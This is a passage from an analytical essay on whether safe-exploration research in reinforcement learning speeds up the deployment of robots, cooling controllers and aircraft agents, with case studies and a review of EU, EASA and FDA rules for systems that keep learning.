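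Funding sources also don't reliably show who will use a method, if anyone, since companies can adopt publicly funded methods and can fund methods that nobody uses. Military funding is worth counting separately because it may indicate a different kind of user. A researcher could identify it by searching acknowledgements for named programmes, such as Assured Autonomy, run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

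Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded the affiliations and Google Scholar citations (as of 27 January 2024) for every paper they kept, and planned to release the annotated list. Anyone with that list could answer part of the question fairly easily by counting how many of the 54 unsafe-exploration papers have company authors and comparing that number with the counts for the other seven kinds of risk.

### What a citation does and doesn't show

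In ETO's 2018–2023 data, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. But a few papers pull such averages up. Among safety articles with US-affiliated authors from 2019 to 2024, about 14% were among the most-cited tenth worldwide for their year, and these received roughly two thirds of the citations. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often a typical paper is cited, and it counts a citation by an engineer at a robot company the same as one by a doctoral student.

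People also cite work they haven't used. Vignola and colleagues cite a paper on controlling the magnetic fields around the plasma in a nuclear fusion reactor, which has little to do with their race car, presumably as an example of what reinforcement learning can do. Safe-exploration papers must often be cited just to show that someone is working on the problem.

Use without citation is the opposite error and probably the more serious one here. The rule that raises a penalty when a robot exceeds its limit takes one line of code. An engineer can copy it from a public code library, put it in a warehouse robot and never write a paper. ETO's *Documentation* warns that commercial and military research may never appear in public, and that nobody knows how much of it there is. Citation counts therefore tend to make research look more academic than it is. A critic can fairly reply that a shortage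 of company citations is what we would expect if companies were using the research without publishing.

Patents are closer to products than papers are, and ETO's almanac has a section on patents for AI safety as a whole. None of the counts described here shows how many patents cite safe-exploration papers in particular. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because patent examiners add some of the citations, so an inventor may never have read the cited paper. Firms also patent things they never build and keep other things secret. Patent offices usually publish an application only after 18 months, so few applications that cite the methods from 2026 can have been published yet.

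If a search found a warehouse company whose patent cites Saunders and colleagues and whose robot runs a Blocker, that would support only the claim about users. It would not show that the company released the robot earlier.

### Following methods from paper to product

A better study would start with a large set of safe-exploration papers and match each with an ordinary reinforcement-learning paper. Each pair should come from the same year, concern the same type of machine, and have similar authors and a similar number of citations in their first two years. Researchers would then trace both sets to the patents that cite them, excluding citations added by examiners, and to the products that use those patents. To catch uses that were not cited, they would also search product manuals, safety filings and public code, and ask engineers what they had used and what they would have done without it.

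A raw count of products is hard to interpret without the matched papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 safe-exploration papers lead to 24 patents and six products, while the 200 matched papers lead to 40 patents and ten products. Safe exploration would then reach the market less often than ordinary research, so the six products would not be a good reason to single it out as the work that gets machines deployed.

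Even that comparison would be unreliable, because if the true rates were equal, a gap at least as wide as six against ten would arise by chance about three times in ten. The study would need about 1,500 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 3% and 5%, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found only 54 on unsafe exploration. The researchers would have to include more papers, perhaps from safe control theory, or study a more common outcome than a finished product, such as a trial on a company's own machines.

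To find out about timing, the study would also need release dates. Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the average number of months from first working prototype to release, before and after a method's publication, for machines that could use it. Let $T'_0$ and $T'_1$ be the same averages for similar machines that could not, for instance because they learn only in simulation. The estimated effect is

$$\Delta=(T_1-T_0)-(T'_1-T'_0).$$

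If the first group went from 48 months to 36 and the second from 45 to 39, then $\Delta=-12-(-6)=-6$, and the method would seem to have brought release forward by six months. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that sped up both kinds of machine, such as cheaper sensors.

This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. Juric and colleagues suggest that applications drive safety research, which is a reason to doubt that they would have. If researchers invent safe-exploration methods because a product is nearly ready, the machines that could use a method will already be moving quickly towards release when the paper appears. The estimated effect of the method would then include a change that was coming anyway. Checking the years before publication would help, since a gap that was already opening then can't be due to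 the paper.

The main obstacle is access. Release dates are usually public, but often only the company knows when it first had a working prototype. The researchers would need cooperation from the firms they were studying, including firms that had used a method without citing it.

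## How learning systems in use got past the danger of exploring

Companies rarely publish the date of a first working prototype, but developers often describe how a system learned, so checking the training method is simpler than comparing dates. If a controller never tried anything risky on the real machine, the danger of doing so can't have delayed its release.

The maker of a warehouse robot can reach a usable controller by four routes:

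1. It can train the controller in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody, and then run it on the real robot (sim-to-real transfer).
2. It can train the controller on recordings of what a human driver or an older controller did.
3. It can let the robot learn on a real floor while a person watches and steps in.
4. It can let the robot learn on a real floor under a safe-exploration method that restricts what it may try.

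Many developers combine these methods. Wendl and colleagues' race car, for example, got its cautious policy from a simulator and then improved on it by safe exploration. The charge depends on whether systems that people use relied on safe exploration, and whether their developers needed the published research.

### Robots that learned to walk in simulation

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) reviewed robots that learn with deep RL (RL with neural networks). They graded each paper by the most realistic conditions in which its researchers had shown the method working. The last column below applies their six levels to the warehouse robot.

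| Level | Where the method has worked | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only in simulation | Simulated aisles |
| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions | One mock aisle |
| 2 | Diverse laboratory conditions | Mock aisles with different floors and loads |
| 3 | Confined real-world operation | One closed-off aisle of a working warehouse |
| 4 | Diverse and representative real-world operation | Many warehouses, with ordinary staff and stock |
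| 5 | Commercial products | Robots that customers have bought |

The levels measure how mature a method is, regardless of how simple its task is. They don't measure accidents, and Tang and colleagues warn that the levels are partly subjective because many papers describe only one real-world trial.

Four-legged walking robots are the clearest commercial success. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have all reported using deep RL to control theirs, for work that includes industrial inspection, deliveries and rescue. None of the walking papers in the review got above level 4, so the evidence for level 5 comes from the companies' own announcements.

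The most mature of these controllers learned in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without damaging anything, and then ran on the real robot with no further training. A simulated leg never behaves quite like a real one, so researchers record how the real motors respond and build that into the simulator. They also vary the simulated robot's physical properties at random, so that the controller learns to cope with a range of bodies that probably includes the real one. For rough ground, many first train a teacher policy that receives exact information about the terrain, then train a second policy to imitate it using only what the robot's own sensors would pick up.

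Researchers have also taught real four-legged robots to walk, and to get up after a fall, by trial and error. Most of that work has stayed in limited laboratory conditions, and Tang and colleagues still listed safe and efficient real-world learning for these robots as an open question. Four-legged robots reached customers anyway, so safe-exploration research can hardly have been necessary for that.

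Wheeled robots are more similar to the warehouse robot, and most commercial ones don't use RL to navigate. Tang and colleagues attribute this to RL's lack of safety, interpretability and ability to generalise. Safety is holding RL back here, but the concern seems to be how a trained controller will behave in a new building. A method that only prevented collisions during training wouldn't remove that concern.

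Across all kinds of robot, the more mature methods were often trained in simulation and then used directly on the real machine. Learning on a real machine requires automatic resets and safe exploration, and Tang and colleagues wrote that these were "still missing in most problem domains". The only alternative they knew of was to have a person present.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that deep RL has done well where the learner can practise extensively on the real task or in an accurate simulator, and where the task changes little afterwards. Its example is an agent that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. The agent did all its training in the simulator and then raced as a fixed controller.

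### Real robots with a person at hand

Simulation works less well for robot hands than for legs, because the forces between a gripper and an unfamiliar object are hard to model. In much recent work, robot arms are therefore trained on the real task. Training usually starts from a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. With this model, the robot can already do the task roughly, and RL makes the last few millimetres of movement more accurate.

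*BEE* (2026) describes unrestricted exploration as "far too costly on real robots" and human corrections as indispensable. In its method, a person corrects the robot's proposed movements, and a second network learns to predict both the correction and how consistent people are about it in each direction. The robot has little freedom in directions where people are consistent and more room to experiment where they vary. For example, if people guiding a plug into a socket always fix a sideways error to within one millimetre but vary by five in how far they push, the method holds the robot 25 times more tightly to the human correction sideways than forwards, because it weights each direction by one over the square of that spread.

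On three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE scored 91.2% on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods given the same amount of practice. It also needed the fewest human interventions on every real task. BEE adds a learned restriction on exploration to human supervision, so the two routes overlap. The restriction appears to serve precision at least as much as safety.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence works on this too. Its paper *RL Token* (2026) also builds RL on top of a vision-language-action model, and the acknowledgements thank the firm's robot operators. *UniIntervene*, the system described earlier that decides when to step in, cites Recovery RL, a 2021 safe-exploration method that learns which situations call for a retreat. So some of the older research is reaching people who train real robots, though a citation doesn't show how much they used it.

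A robot can also adapt without retraining. In *VLRLA* (2026), the network's internal settings stay fixed after release, but it receives a running record of what the robot has tried and what reward followed. The method improved how well real robots handled objects. Exploring is still dangerous, though, because a robot that tries a new grip after the last one failed is experimenting on whatever it is holding.

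### The cooling trials

The best-documented case of deliberate experiment on working equipment comes from air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two live trials, each three months long, by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems. One was at a university, where a single plant cooled several buildings, and the other was in a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

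Both plants chill water and pump it round the buildings. Their energy use depends on settings such as the water temperature, the pump flow and the number of chillers running, which engineers normally set with fixed rules. In the trials, a learned controller called BCOOLER chose these settings instead. It read 50 measurements every five minutes and chose 12 settings, and it received a higher reward when the plant used less energy.

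Neither simulation nor recorded data would have been enough. The team had no accurate simulator of the plants. It had several months of records, but the old rules nearly always produced the same settings under the same conditions, so the records contained little evidence about how other settings would perform. Networks trained on these records often learned to predict energy use from the weather and the demand for cooling, and ignored the settings.

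BCOOLER therefore experimented on the working plant. Each day it controlled the plant, it made 288 decisions, and in 5% of them, about 14, it tried a promising action instead of the one it rated best. To learn how some equipment affected energy use, the team eventually trained it only on data from the days it was in control, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data.

#### What it could try

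Before the trials, the team and the building managers listed 59 limits on the settings and 24 limits on what the sensors should read afterwards. BCOOLER could always respect the limits on settings by rejecting any combination that broke one. The limits on sensor readings were harder to respect because the controller had to predict the effects of each choice, such as whether the water would stay below 45°F for the next 15 minutes.

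Ten neural networks made each prediction separately. For every one of up to 100,000 possible choices, BCOOLER took the average of the ten predictions, $\mu_c$, and their spread, $\sigma_c$. It kept the choice only if

$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\le u,$$

where $u$ is the limit. Suppose the networks predict 44.2°F for one choice, with a spread of 0.5, and 43.9°F for another, with a spread of 1.4. The first comes to 44.7 and passes. The second comes to 45.3 and fails, although its average prediction is cooler.

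The controller then compared the surviving settings by predicted energy use, $\mu_E$, and the spread of that prediction, $\sigma_E$. Normally it picked the setting with the lowest $\mu_E+\sigma_E$, which penalised uncertainty. When exploring, it favoured settings with a low $\mu_E-\sigma_E$, which made it more likely to try those whose energy use was uncertain. Uncertainty about whether a setting would break a limit still counted against it.

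Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller shouldn't switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

#### Handing back control

The building-management system checked each choice again and could alter it. If no choice survived the filtering, or if a sensor reading broke a limit by more than the agreed tolerance, the old rules took over. The DeepMind team or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off whenever its recommendations worried them, and someone at Trane then had to switch it back on.

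BCOOLER and the old rules ran each plant on alternate days. The team excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had already tuned the old rules, so the savings compared with an average plant might be larger. But the savings shrank in hot weather, and the trials ran between the hot and cold seasons, so they might be smaller over a full summer.

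BCOOLER broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the old rules did. Several times the team found that the limits forbade BCOOLER from doing things the old rules already did, and it worked with Trane to relax those limits.

These trials did use safe exploration, and the savings probably depended on it, although Luo and colleagues had no time to test versions with individual features removed. It is less clear whether the trials needed safe-exploration *research*. Luo and colleagues cite neither García and Fernández's survey nor Dalal and colleagues' 2018 paper, which had used data-centre cooling as an example. They relate their treatment of uncertainty to work on exploration in general and on learning from recorded data. Hans and colleagues suggested in 2008 that control of industrial plants be returned to the existing system, but an engineer could easily have thought of this unaided.

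The benefit was lower energy use, and there was no sign that violations fell. This fits the critics' description of a safety technique that mainly makes a product possible. The stakes were also low, since the likely harms were stuffy rooms and worn equipment.

### Google's data centres, and what counts as deployment

BCOOLER grew out of earlier work on Google's own data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, recount that DeepMind and Google built a system in 2016 that recommended settings to human operators. By 2018 its successor was controlling the cooling directly. Cooling Post reported that every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of many combinations of actions, and, among those that met its safety constraints, chose the one predicted to use the least energy.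 The local control system then verified the choice before carrying it out. The operators still supervised, and ITOps Times counted eight safety mechanisms. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*, the improvement under direct control grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months.

Researchers disagree about whether this was RL. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, listed it as an application of RL to a physical system. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, doesn't count it as confirmed RL without a public first-hand source showing that the controller used RL rather than *predictive control*. A predictive controller forecasts the result of each option and picks the best, and it doesn't need to experiment. Rawat isn't quite consistent, since the same chapter describes BCOOLER as building on "earlier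 reinforcement learning" at Google. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, call BCOOLER's core algorithm "similar" to the one in the data centres.

The label matters because only a system that experiments has an exploration problem. The growth from 12% to 30% suggests that the system learned from its own operation, but a system can collect useful data without anyone deliberately trying unusual settings. The data centres are therefore good evidence that constraints and local checks helped bring a learned controller into everyday use, but weaker evidence about safe exploration.

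#### Few "real-world" papers meet the standard

Rawat required evidence of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards it had and how its effects were measured. Few cases qualify, because many papers labelled "real-world" report only results from simulators or from replaying old data. The chapter excludes robots, so this finding doesn't apply to Tang and colleagues' walking robots. Rawat treats even BCOOLER as two field trials rather than a lasting rollout.

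In the cases that qualify, the learner usually controls one small part of an existing system. Several relied on recorded data. Meta, for example, trained a learner on more than a billion logged steps of advertising auctions, but used it only to tune the settings of a bidding program it already trusted, because an undertrained bidder can lose millions within hours. Meta's system for deciding whether to send someone a notification also learned first from its predecessor's logs. The company then tried it on a fraction of users, with some exploration, and retrained it daily.

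A budget hotel chain in China used a simpler method, which limited the size of each experiment. In a 2015 pilot at five Shanghai hotels, a learning system recommended an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%. It experimented one time in ten, and could then move the discount only one step from the current best. If a hotel's best discount was 10%, the system could try 20% but not 30%. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% compared with similar hotels, and the chain adopted the system.

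The hotels' cap is literally safe exploration, and it can be written in one line of a specification. Amodei and colleagues had expected such rules to suffice when designers know in advance what can go wrong. Here the designers know that a bad discount costs some revenue, and roughly how much.

### Cars

Driving should be a good test, because exploring on a public road is obviously dangerous. In 2024 Tang and colleagues found RL for urban driving only in simulation and in tightly confined field tests. They describe two experiments on real vehicles. In one, Kendall and colleagues taught a car to follow a lane with a safety driver aboard, rewarding it for how far it got before the driver took over. The driver's interventions protected the car, and the system also learned from them what to avoid. In the other, Jang and colleagues put a learned cruise-control policy into 100 vehicles to smooth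 traffic. Fixed thresholds kept the policy's commands within safe bounds.

The lane-following car relied on human supervision. A simple check was enough to get the learned cruise control policy onto real roads, but the check was a set of hand-written limits, and smoothing traffic is a much narrower job than driving a taxi.

Neither experiment shows how robotaxi companies train the software now in their cars. A company could use RL heavily in a simulator and then deploy a fixed driving policy, as the Gran Turismo team did. It would then never need to explore with passengers aboard, and safe exploration would again have been unnecessary for the release. The critics' case would be much stronger if a company had let its cars experiment in traffic only after a safety method made that acceptable.

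### The X-62A

The strongest candidate for a case where a safety method allowed a learning system to be used is the X-62A, also called VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate how other aircraft handle. AI agents from a DARPA programme flew it over Edwards Air Force Base in California in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported that the agents flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, with a safety pilot on board to take over if anything went wrong. The team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulator.

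The agents had learned in simulation, not in the air. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, a defence company that helped develop them, describes extensive RL training followed by a staged series of tests before live flight. Human supervision and a separate safety system made them acceptable to fly.

According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had been "historically prohibited due to high risk and lack of independent control". The commandant of the Test Pilot School said that the X-62A team had "fundamentally changed the conversation". The aircraft's safety pilots could disengage the agent without relying on it, and the programme went on to fly dogfights.

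The aircraft also has what officials call a safety trip system. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called its design the key to speeding up tests. The team can fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety issues.

This is close to the evidence needed to support the claim about timing. Learned pilots were not allowed to fly because there was no independent control, and they flew once somebody supplied it. The safety switch made the flights permissible, but it prevented no accidents during the dogfights because the human pilots never used it.

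More ambitious flights followed. DefenseScoop reported 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights. In another campaign, an agent trained on billions of simulated missions flew missile-evasion manoeuvres, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*. A critic could fairly cite Stafford and colleagues' example of autonomous weapons, in which a partial safety improvement persuades a cautious military to go ahead.

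The case still doesn't fit the charge against safe exploration well. A pilot with an off switch is a much older idea than a shield for an RL agent, and none of these accounts credits safe-exploration research with the design. The agents improved between flights and did not learn by trial and error in the air. The X-62A is also a test aircraft, and finding a difference from the simulator while a pilot is ready to take over may prevent an accident in a later aircraft with nobody aboard. Whether the total risk rises depends on what the air force builds afterwards.

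### Was exploration the obstacle?

The lack of a safe-exploration method can't have delayed deployment where simulation was enough, as it was for the walking robots. A perfect method for learning safely on real ground might have given ANYbotics a better robot, but the company didn't have to wait for that method. The same is true of the bidding system, which learned from logs.

In other fields, learned controllers have stalled because of problems that safe exploration wouldn't solve. Researchers have spent over a decade on RL for *service orchestration*, deciding how many copies of a program a data centre should run and where. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, report that nobody uses it in production at scale. When they delayed the measurements reaching one well-known learned controller, it beat the simple controller bundled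 with its simulator by 965 cost units, but it beat a controller resembling the one operators use by only 23. They blame publication incentives that reward beating convenient baselines. A firm that already has a decent controller has little reason to switch for such a small gain, however safely the new one learns.

Electricity grids are a harder case for defenders of safe exploration. The danger is serious, and researchers have developed many safe RL methods for grids. Yet *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that training on real systems was rare and mostly confined to low-risk settings such as energy management in buildings, while work on grids stayed in simulation. Some of the safe methods had trouble enforcing limits early in training and needed practice in a simulator first. Developers, then, had not trusted the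 methods enough to try them on real grids, where they would matter most.

Looking only at systems already in use can make exploration seem like less of an obstacle than it is, because products that failed for lack of a safe way to learn are left out. Tang and colleagues name several areas where neither simulation nor real-world practice has been good enough, including robots that physically work with people. They found far fewer real-world successes there. If safe exploration makes new deployments possible, it will probably be in areas like these.

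#### Learning is moving onto real machines

A defender of safe exploration would say that its methods will matter more as robots learn outside simulators. A critic would agree, because that is when the methods could start to bring releases forward. The 2026 work on robot arms gives that prediction some support. *UniIntervene* cites Wang, Li and colleagues' *Learning while deploying* (2026), which concerns RL across a fleet of robots, and an engineer can't stand beside every robot when a fleet is in customers' buildings.

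So far, though, developers have mostly found ways to need less exploration. A robot arm that starts from a large pretrained model tries fewer bad actions, and people catch many of those that remain. Money is also part of the pressure to explore less. *BEE* criticizes free exploration as too expensive, and a method that shortens practice or prevents broken grippers will appeal to a company even if no person was ever in danger.

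Gazi and colleagues, who study systems that interact with people, point out another limit. Their main example is a phone app that learns when to send health prompts. Such apps already learn during clinical trials, but a user may delete one that experiments badly. A safe-exploration method for these apps would have to limit annoyance as well as injury, and the methods tested on race cars and Martian terrain weren't designed for that.

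If the methods do start to replace human supervision, the effect on total risk will depend on how much more learning firms then do. Suppose an operator who costs $30 an hour can watch one warehouse robot as it learns, and a new method lets the same operator watch five. Supervision then costs $6 per robot-hour, and a firm that spends the same amount on it gets five times as many hours of learning near people. Injuries per robot-hour would have to fall by more than 80% for total injuries in training to go down. BEE's low intervention rate on a plug-and-socket task shows that the labour saving is real, but it doesn't show that fewer people would be hurt.

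## What regulators ask of systems that keep learning

A firm that wants its warehouse robot to keep learning in customers' buildings may need official approval as well as a cheap way to supervise it. If approval required proof that the robot learns safely, a safe-exploration method could directly speed up its release. But European and American rules mostly let firms avoid providing that proof by finishing the learning before they sell the product.

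### Frozen and continuing learners

A robot maker can freeze the controller before sale, so that every robot follows the same policy until someone replaces the controller. It can also collect records from the robots, train and test a new controller at its own site, and send it out every three months, say. The robots then improve, but each version is frozen while it works near people. A *continuing learner* instead changes its own policy while it works at the customer's site.

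It is hard to separate systems that keep learning from those that don't. The *VLRLA* robots keep experimenting while their network settings stay fixed, and a frozen program can also include some random actions. A rule that applies only when a model's settings change would cover neither case.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, those duties apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of those standards, on quality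 management, had appeared. These duties therefore can't yet have forced anyone to delay a release, though some firms may have prepared early.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for systems that keep learning. A developer that substantially modifies a high-risk system must put it through a new conformity assessment, the official check against the Act's requirements. Changes that come from continued learning don't trigger a new assessment if the developer fixed them in advance and documented them at the first one. The developer must also control feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort the data the system later learns from. It must monitor the system after release, and the Act's preamble (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives continued learning as one reason.

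A bound on violations during learning would help show that the developer had controlled the risk, but it wouldn't address feedback loops. It also may not count as a description of changes fixed in advance. With Wendl and colleagues' method, a developer can state a limit on violations during a run, but not which route the robot will take. It is unclear whether an assessor would accept limits on behaviour instead of a list of changes. A developer who freezes the model avoids this problem and faces only the ordinary high-risk duties.

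Many learned controllers may not count as high-risk. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or better performance don't count. A route planner that exists to speed up deliveries probably wouldn't have a safety function, but a learned shield that keeps a delivery robot away from people would. Under this law, adding the shield could therefore mean more paperwork than leaving it out.

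The Omnibus also lets developers test more kinds of high-risk product in real conditions before release, "subject to sufficient safeguards". Safe exploration may matter more here than at final approval, because a robot can injure someone during a trial even if its maker stops it from learning afterwards. A developer might offer a bound on safety violations as one such safeguard.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

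The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contains the most direct rule about harm during learning. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers warehouse robots, but not ordinary road vehicles, military machines, or research machines in temporary laboratory use.

The manufacturer must set the limits of the robot's safety functions in a risk assessment. After that, neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". A machine with what the regulation calls self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the way the machine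 is meant to evolve.

This still allows learning within fixed limits. A robot could learn a quicker way past the packers as long as its speed cap near people stayed the same. It could also extend its safe region step by step, as Murali and colleagues' rover does, but only within an area the manufacturer had already defined.

A limit on the average number of safety violations would not satisfy the rule, because it permits some dangerous events. A high-probability guarantee comes closer, but if each robot has a 1% chance of ever breaking its limit, a maker with 1,000 robots should expect about ten to do so. The regulation defines risk partly by probability, so it doesn't require certainty, but it does require manufacturers to prevent hazardous changes rather than just limit how often they happen. A shield that enforces fixed limits whatever the learner proposes fits that wording much better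 than a limit on the average does.

According to the European Parliament's summary in *Regulation on machinery products*, outside assessment is compulsory when a self-evolving component uses machine learning to perform a safety function. If a conventional scanner stops a robot near people and the learner only chooses routes, the learner doesn't need this assessment. A learned shield like Saunders and colleagues' Blocker probably would. The easy course for a manufacturer is to keep machine learning out of the safety equipment and rely on fixed checks, much as the operators of the cooling plants did.

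If a learned shield is frozen, its maker no longer has to worry about hazardous changes in use, but the shield may still need outside assessment. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour". The term might cover only machines that learn after deployment, or it might also cover the much more common models that learn only during training, which would include a frozen shield.

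The Omnibus made the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP. The European Commission must now add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to it, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide, gives 2 August 2028 as the date they should apply. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards, according to a note from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). Most of those standards are also unfinished, so nobody can yet look up what would count as adequate proof of safe learning.

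### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules. Its main technical document so far is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. The current version dates from March 2024, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third version for 2024 to 2027. EASA wrote the guidance for models that finish training before approval and left models that keep learning in operation for later.

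EASA's first formal proposal followed in November 2025. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it deals with assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers supervised and unsupervised learning. In both, a model learns from data without having to try actions out. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

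A developer whose system keeps learning would thus have no settled test to pass, and no obvious place in the application for a bound on violations. Developers are expected to freeze the system instead. Aviation is the market most firmly closed to systems that keep learning. A convincing method could help open it, but EASA would first have to write rules for that kind of learning.

The terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list safe use as one objective and enabling "the deployment of AI" as another. The agency evidently regards proof of safety as a way to get AI into service. Critics say much the same about safety research, but EASA doesn't consider it a problem.

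### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving changes before they happen. A December 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. The FDA gives the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that it reissued in August 2025.

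A plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and its benefits and risks. In one of the FDA's invented examples, software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided that its ability to catch real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original's. This resembles a constrained learning problem in which the software is rewarded for reducing false alarms, subject to a limit on missed emergencies. But the condition applies to the finished update, which the manufacturer tests on separate data, so it doesn't limit harm while the software is learning.

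The example continues with a version that also learns to predict instability before it starts. The plan didn't include that ability, so the manufacturer can't advertise it without a new submission. This is awkward for reinforcement learning, which is attractive largely because the system may find something its designers hadn't thought of.

Systems that keep learning are eligible in principle, because the guidance explicitly includes devices that update themselves. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) confirms that plans under the August 2025 version must still state whether changes are automatic or manual. A safe-exploration bound could supply part of these guardrails, but the manufacturer would also have to show that each update still met the agreed performance criteria. In all six of the FDA's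 examples, the manufacturer rather than the device makes the change.

Manufacturers can easily freeze a device's learning. Under the guidance, if a manufacturer can't fix the problems with its plan for later changes, the FDA may authorise the device once the plan has been withdrawn. The device can then go on sale without the planned changes, so a poor case for continued learning need not delay the first release. A better case would mainly speed up later updates.

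### When a safe method could change the release date

Under the FDA's procedure, the AI Act and EASA's guidance, a developer whose product works well enough when frozen has little legal reason to wait for safe exploration. Freezing does less to satisfy the Machinery Regulation, but a manufacturer can usually avoid this problem by having conventional equipment perform the safety function. For products like these, the research probably has little effect on when regulators allow a release.

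The critics have a stronger case for products that are worth buying only if they adapt on the spot. Suppose a warehouse rearranges its shelves every week. A robot updated quarterly would always be out of date, and a firm might not sell one until the robot could legally learn on site. A safe-exploration method that satisfied the regulator would then create a market, and robots would start learning near people. But the firm could instead send out a newly tested controller every week, so the method speeds up deployment only if such substitutes are too slow or too expensive.

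Legal texts set out what a firm would have to prove, but they don't show whether any firm is waiting to prove it. Better evidence would be a case where a regulator rejected a system that keeps learning because it lacked a bound on harm, then approved it once it had one. The FDA recommends that public summaries of devices describe their change plans, so researchers could at least count how many authorised plans allow automatic updates.

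### Research that makes stricter rules possible

The release argument also treats the regulator's standard as fixed. Critch, whose post supplied that argument, gives a reason to think research can change that standard. Legislators are reluctant to require something that looks technically impossible, and companies can resist a demand more easily when the solution is ten years away than when it is one. Researchers make the demand look more reasonable by publishing a working method, and so do companies that adopt it, even if their competitors still insist it can't be done. Critch considered this the most important way for computer scientists to help with existential safety, but his examples were fairness and interpretability research, not safe exploration.

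In the earlier threshold-model example, a method that halved the accident rate brought release forward by two years. If the regulator responds by halving the permitted rate, release moves back to its original date and the robot is twice as safe at release. If the regulator requires a larger improvement than the method provides, the research delays release.

One provision of the Machinery Regulation could work this way. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every safety objective, the machine must come as close as possible to meeting them. Once a published method had enabled a robot to learn near people without collisions, a manufacturer would find it harder to argue that occasional collisions are unavoidable.

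Other provisions could have the opposite effect. One ground for requiring outside assessment is uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks, and the Commission can move a category to the less strict list when the grounds no longer apply. Good methods for bounding harm could therefore lead to lighter checks on manufacturers. In the United States, many new devices need only match one already on the market. The FDA compares them with the version of that device that preceded any changes made under its plan, so what a device learns in use doesn't automatically raise the standard for its competitors.

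Critch also insisted that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are. A few runs with small race cars, for example, are not enough to justify telling a legislator that a system can learn safely around warehouse workers.

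## How other safety technologies changed behaviour

Nobody has run robots with safe-exploration methods for long enough to see how people respond to them, but safety measures in cars, mines and chatbots have longer records. *Risk compensation* means taking more risk in an activity, or doing more of it, because a safety measure has made it safer. For example, a packer who trusts a warehouse robot may stop looking up when it passes, and a manager who trusts it may buy thirty more. The claim that safe-exploration research speeds up deployment is about decisions like the manager's, but most research on risk compensation studies behaviour like the packer's.

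### What drivers did with safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without such features.

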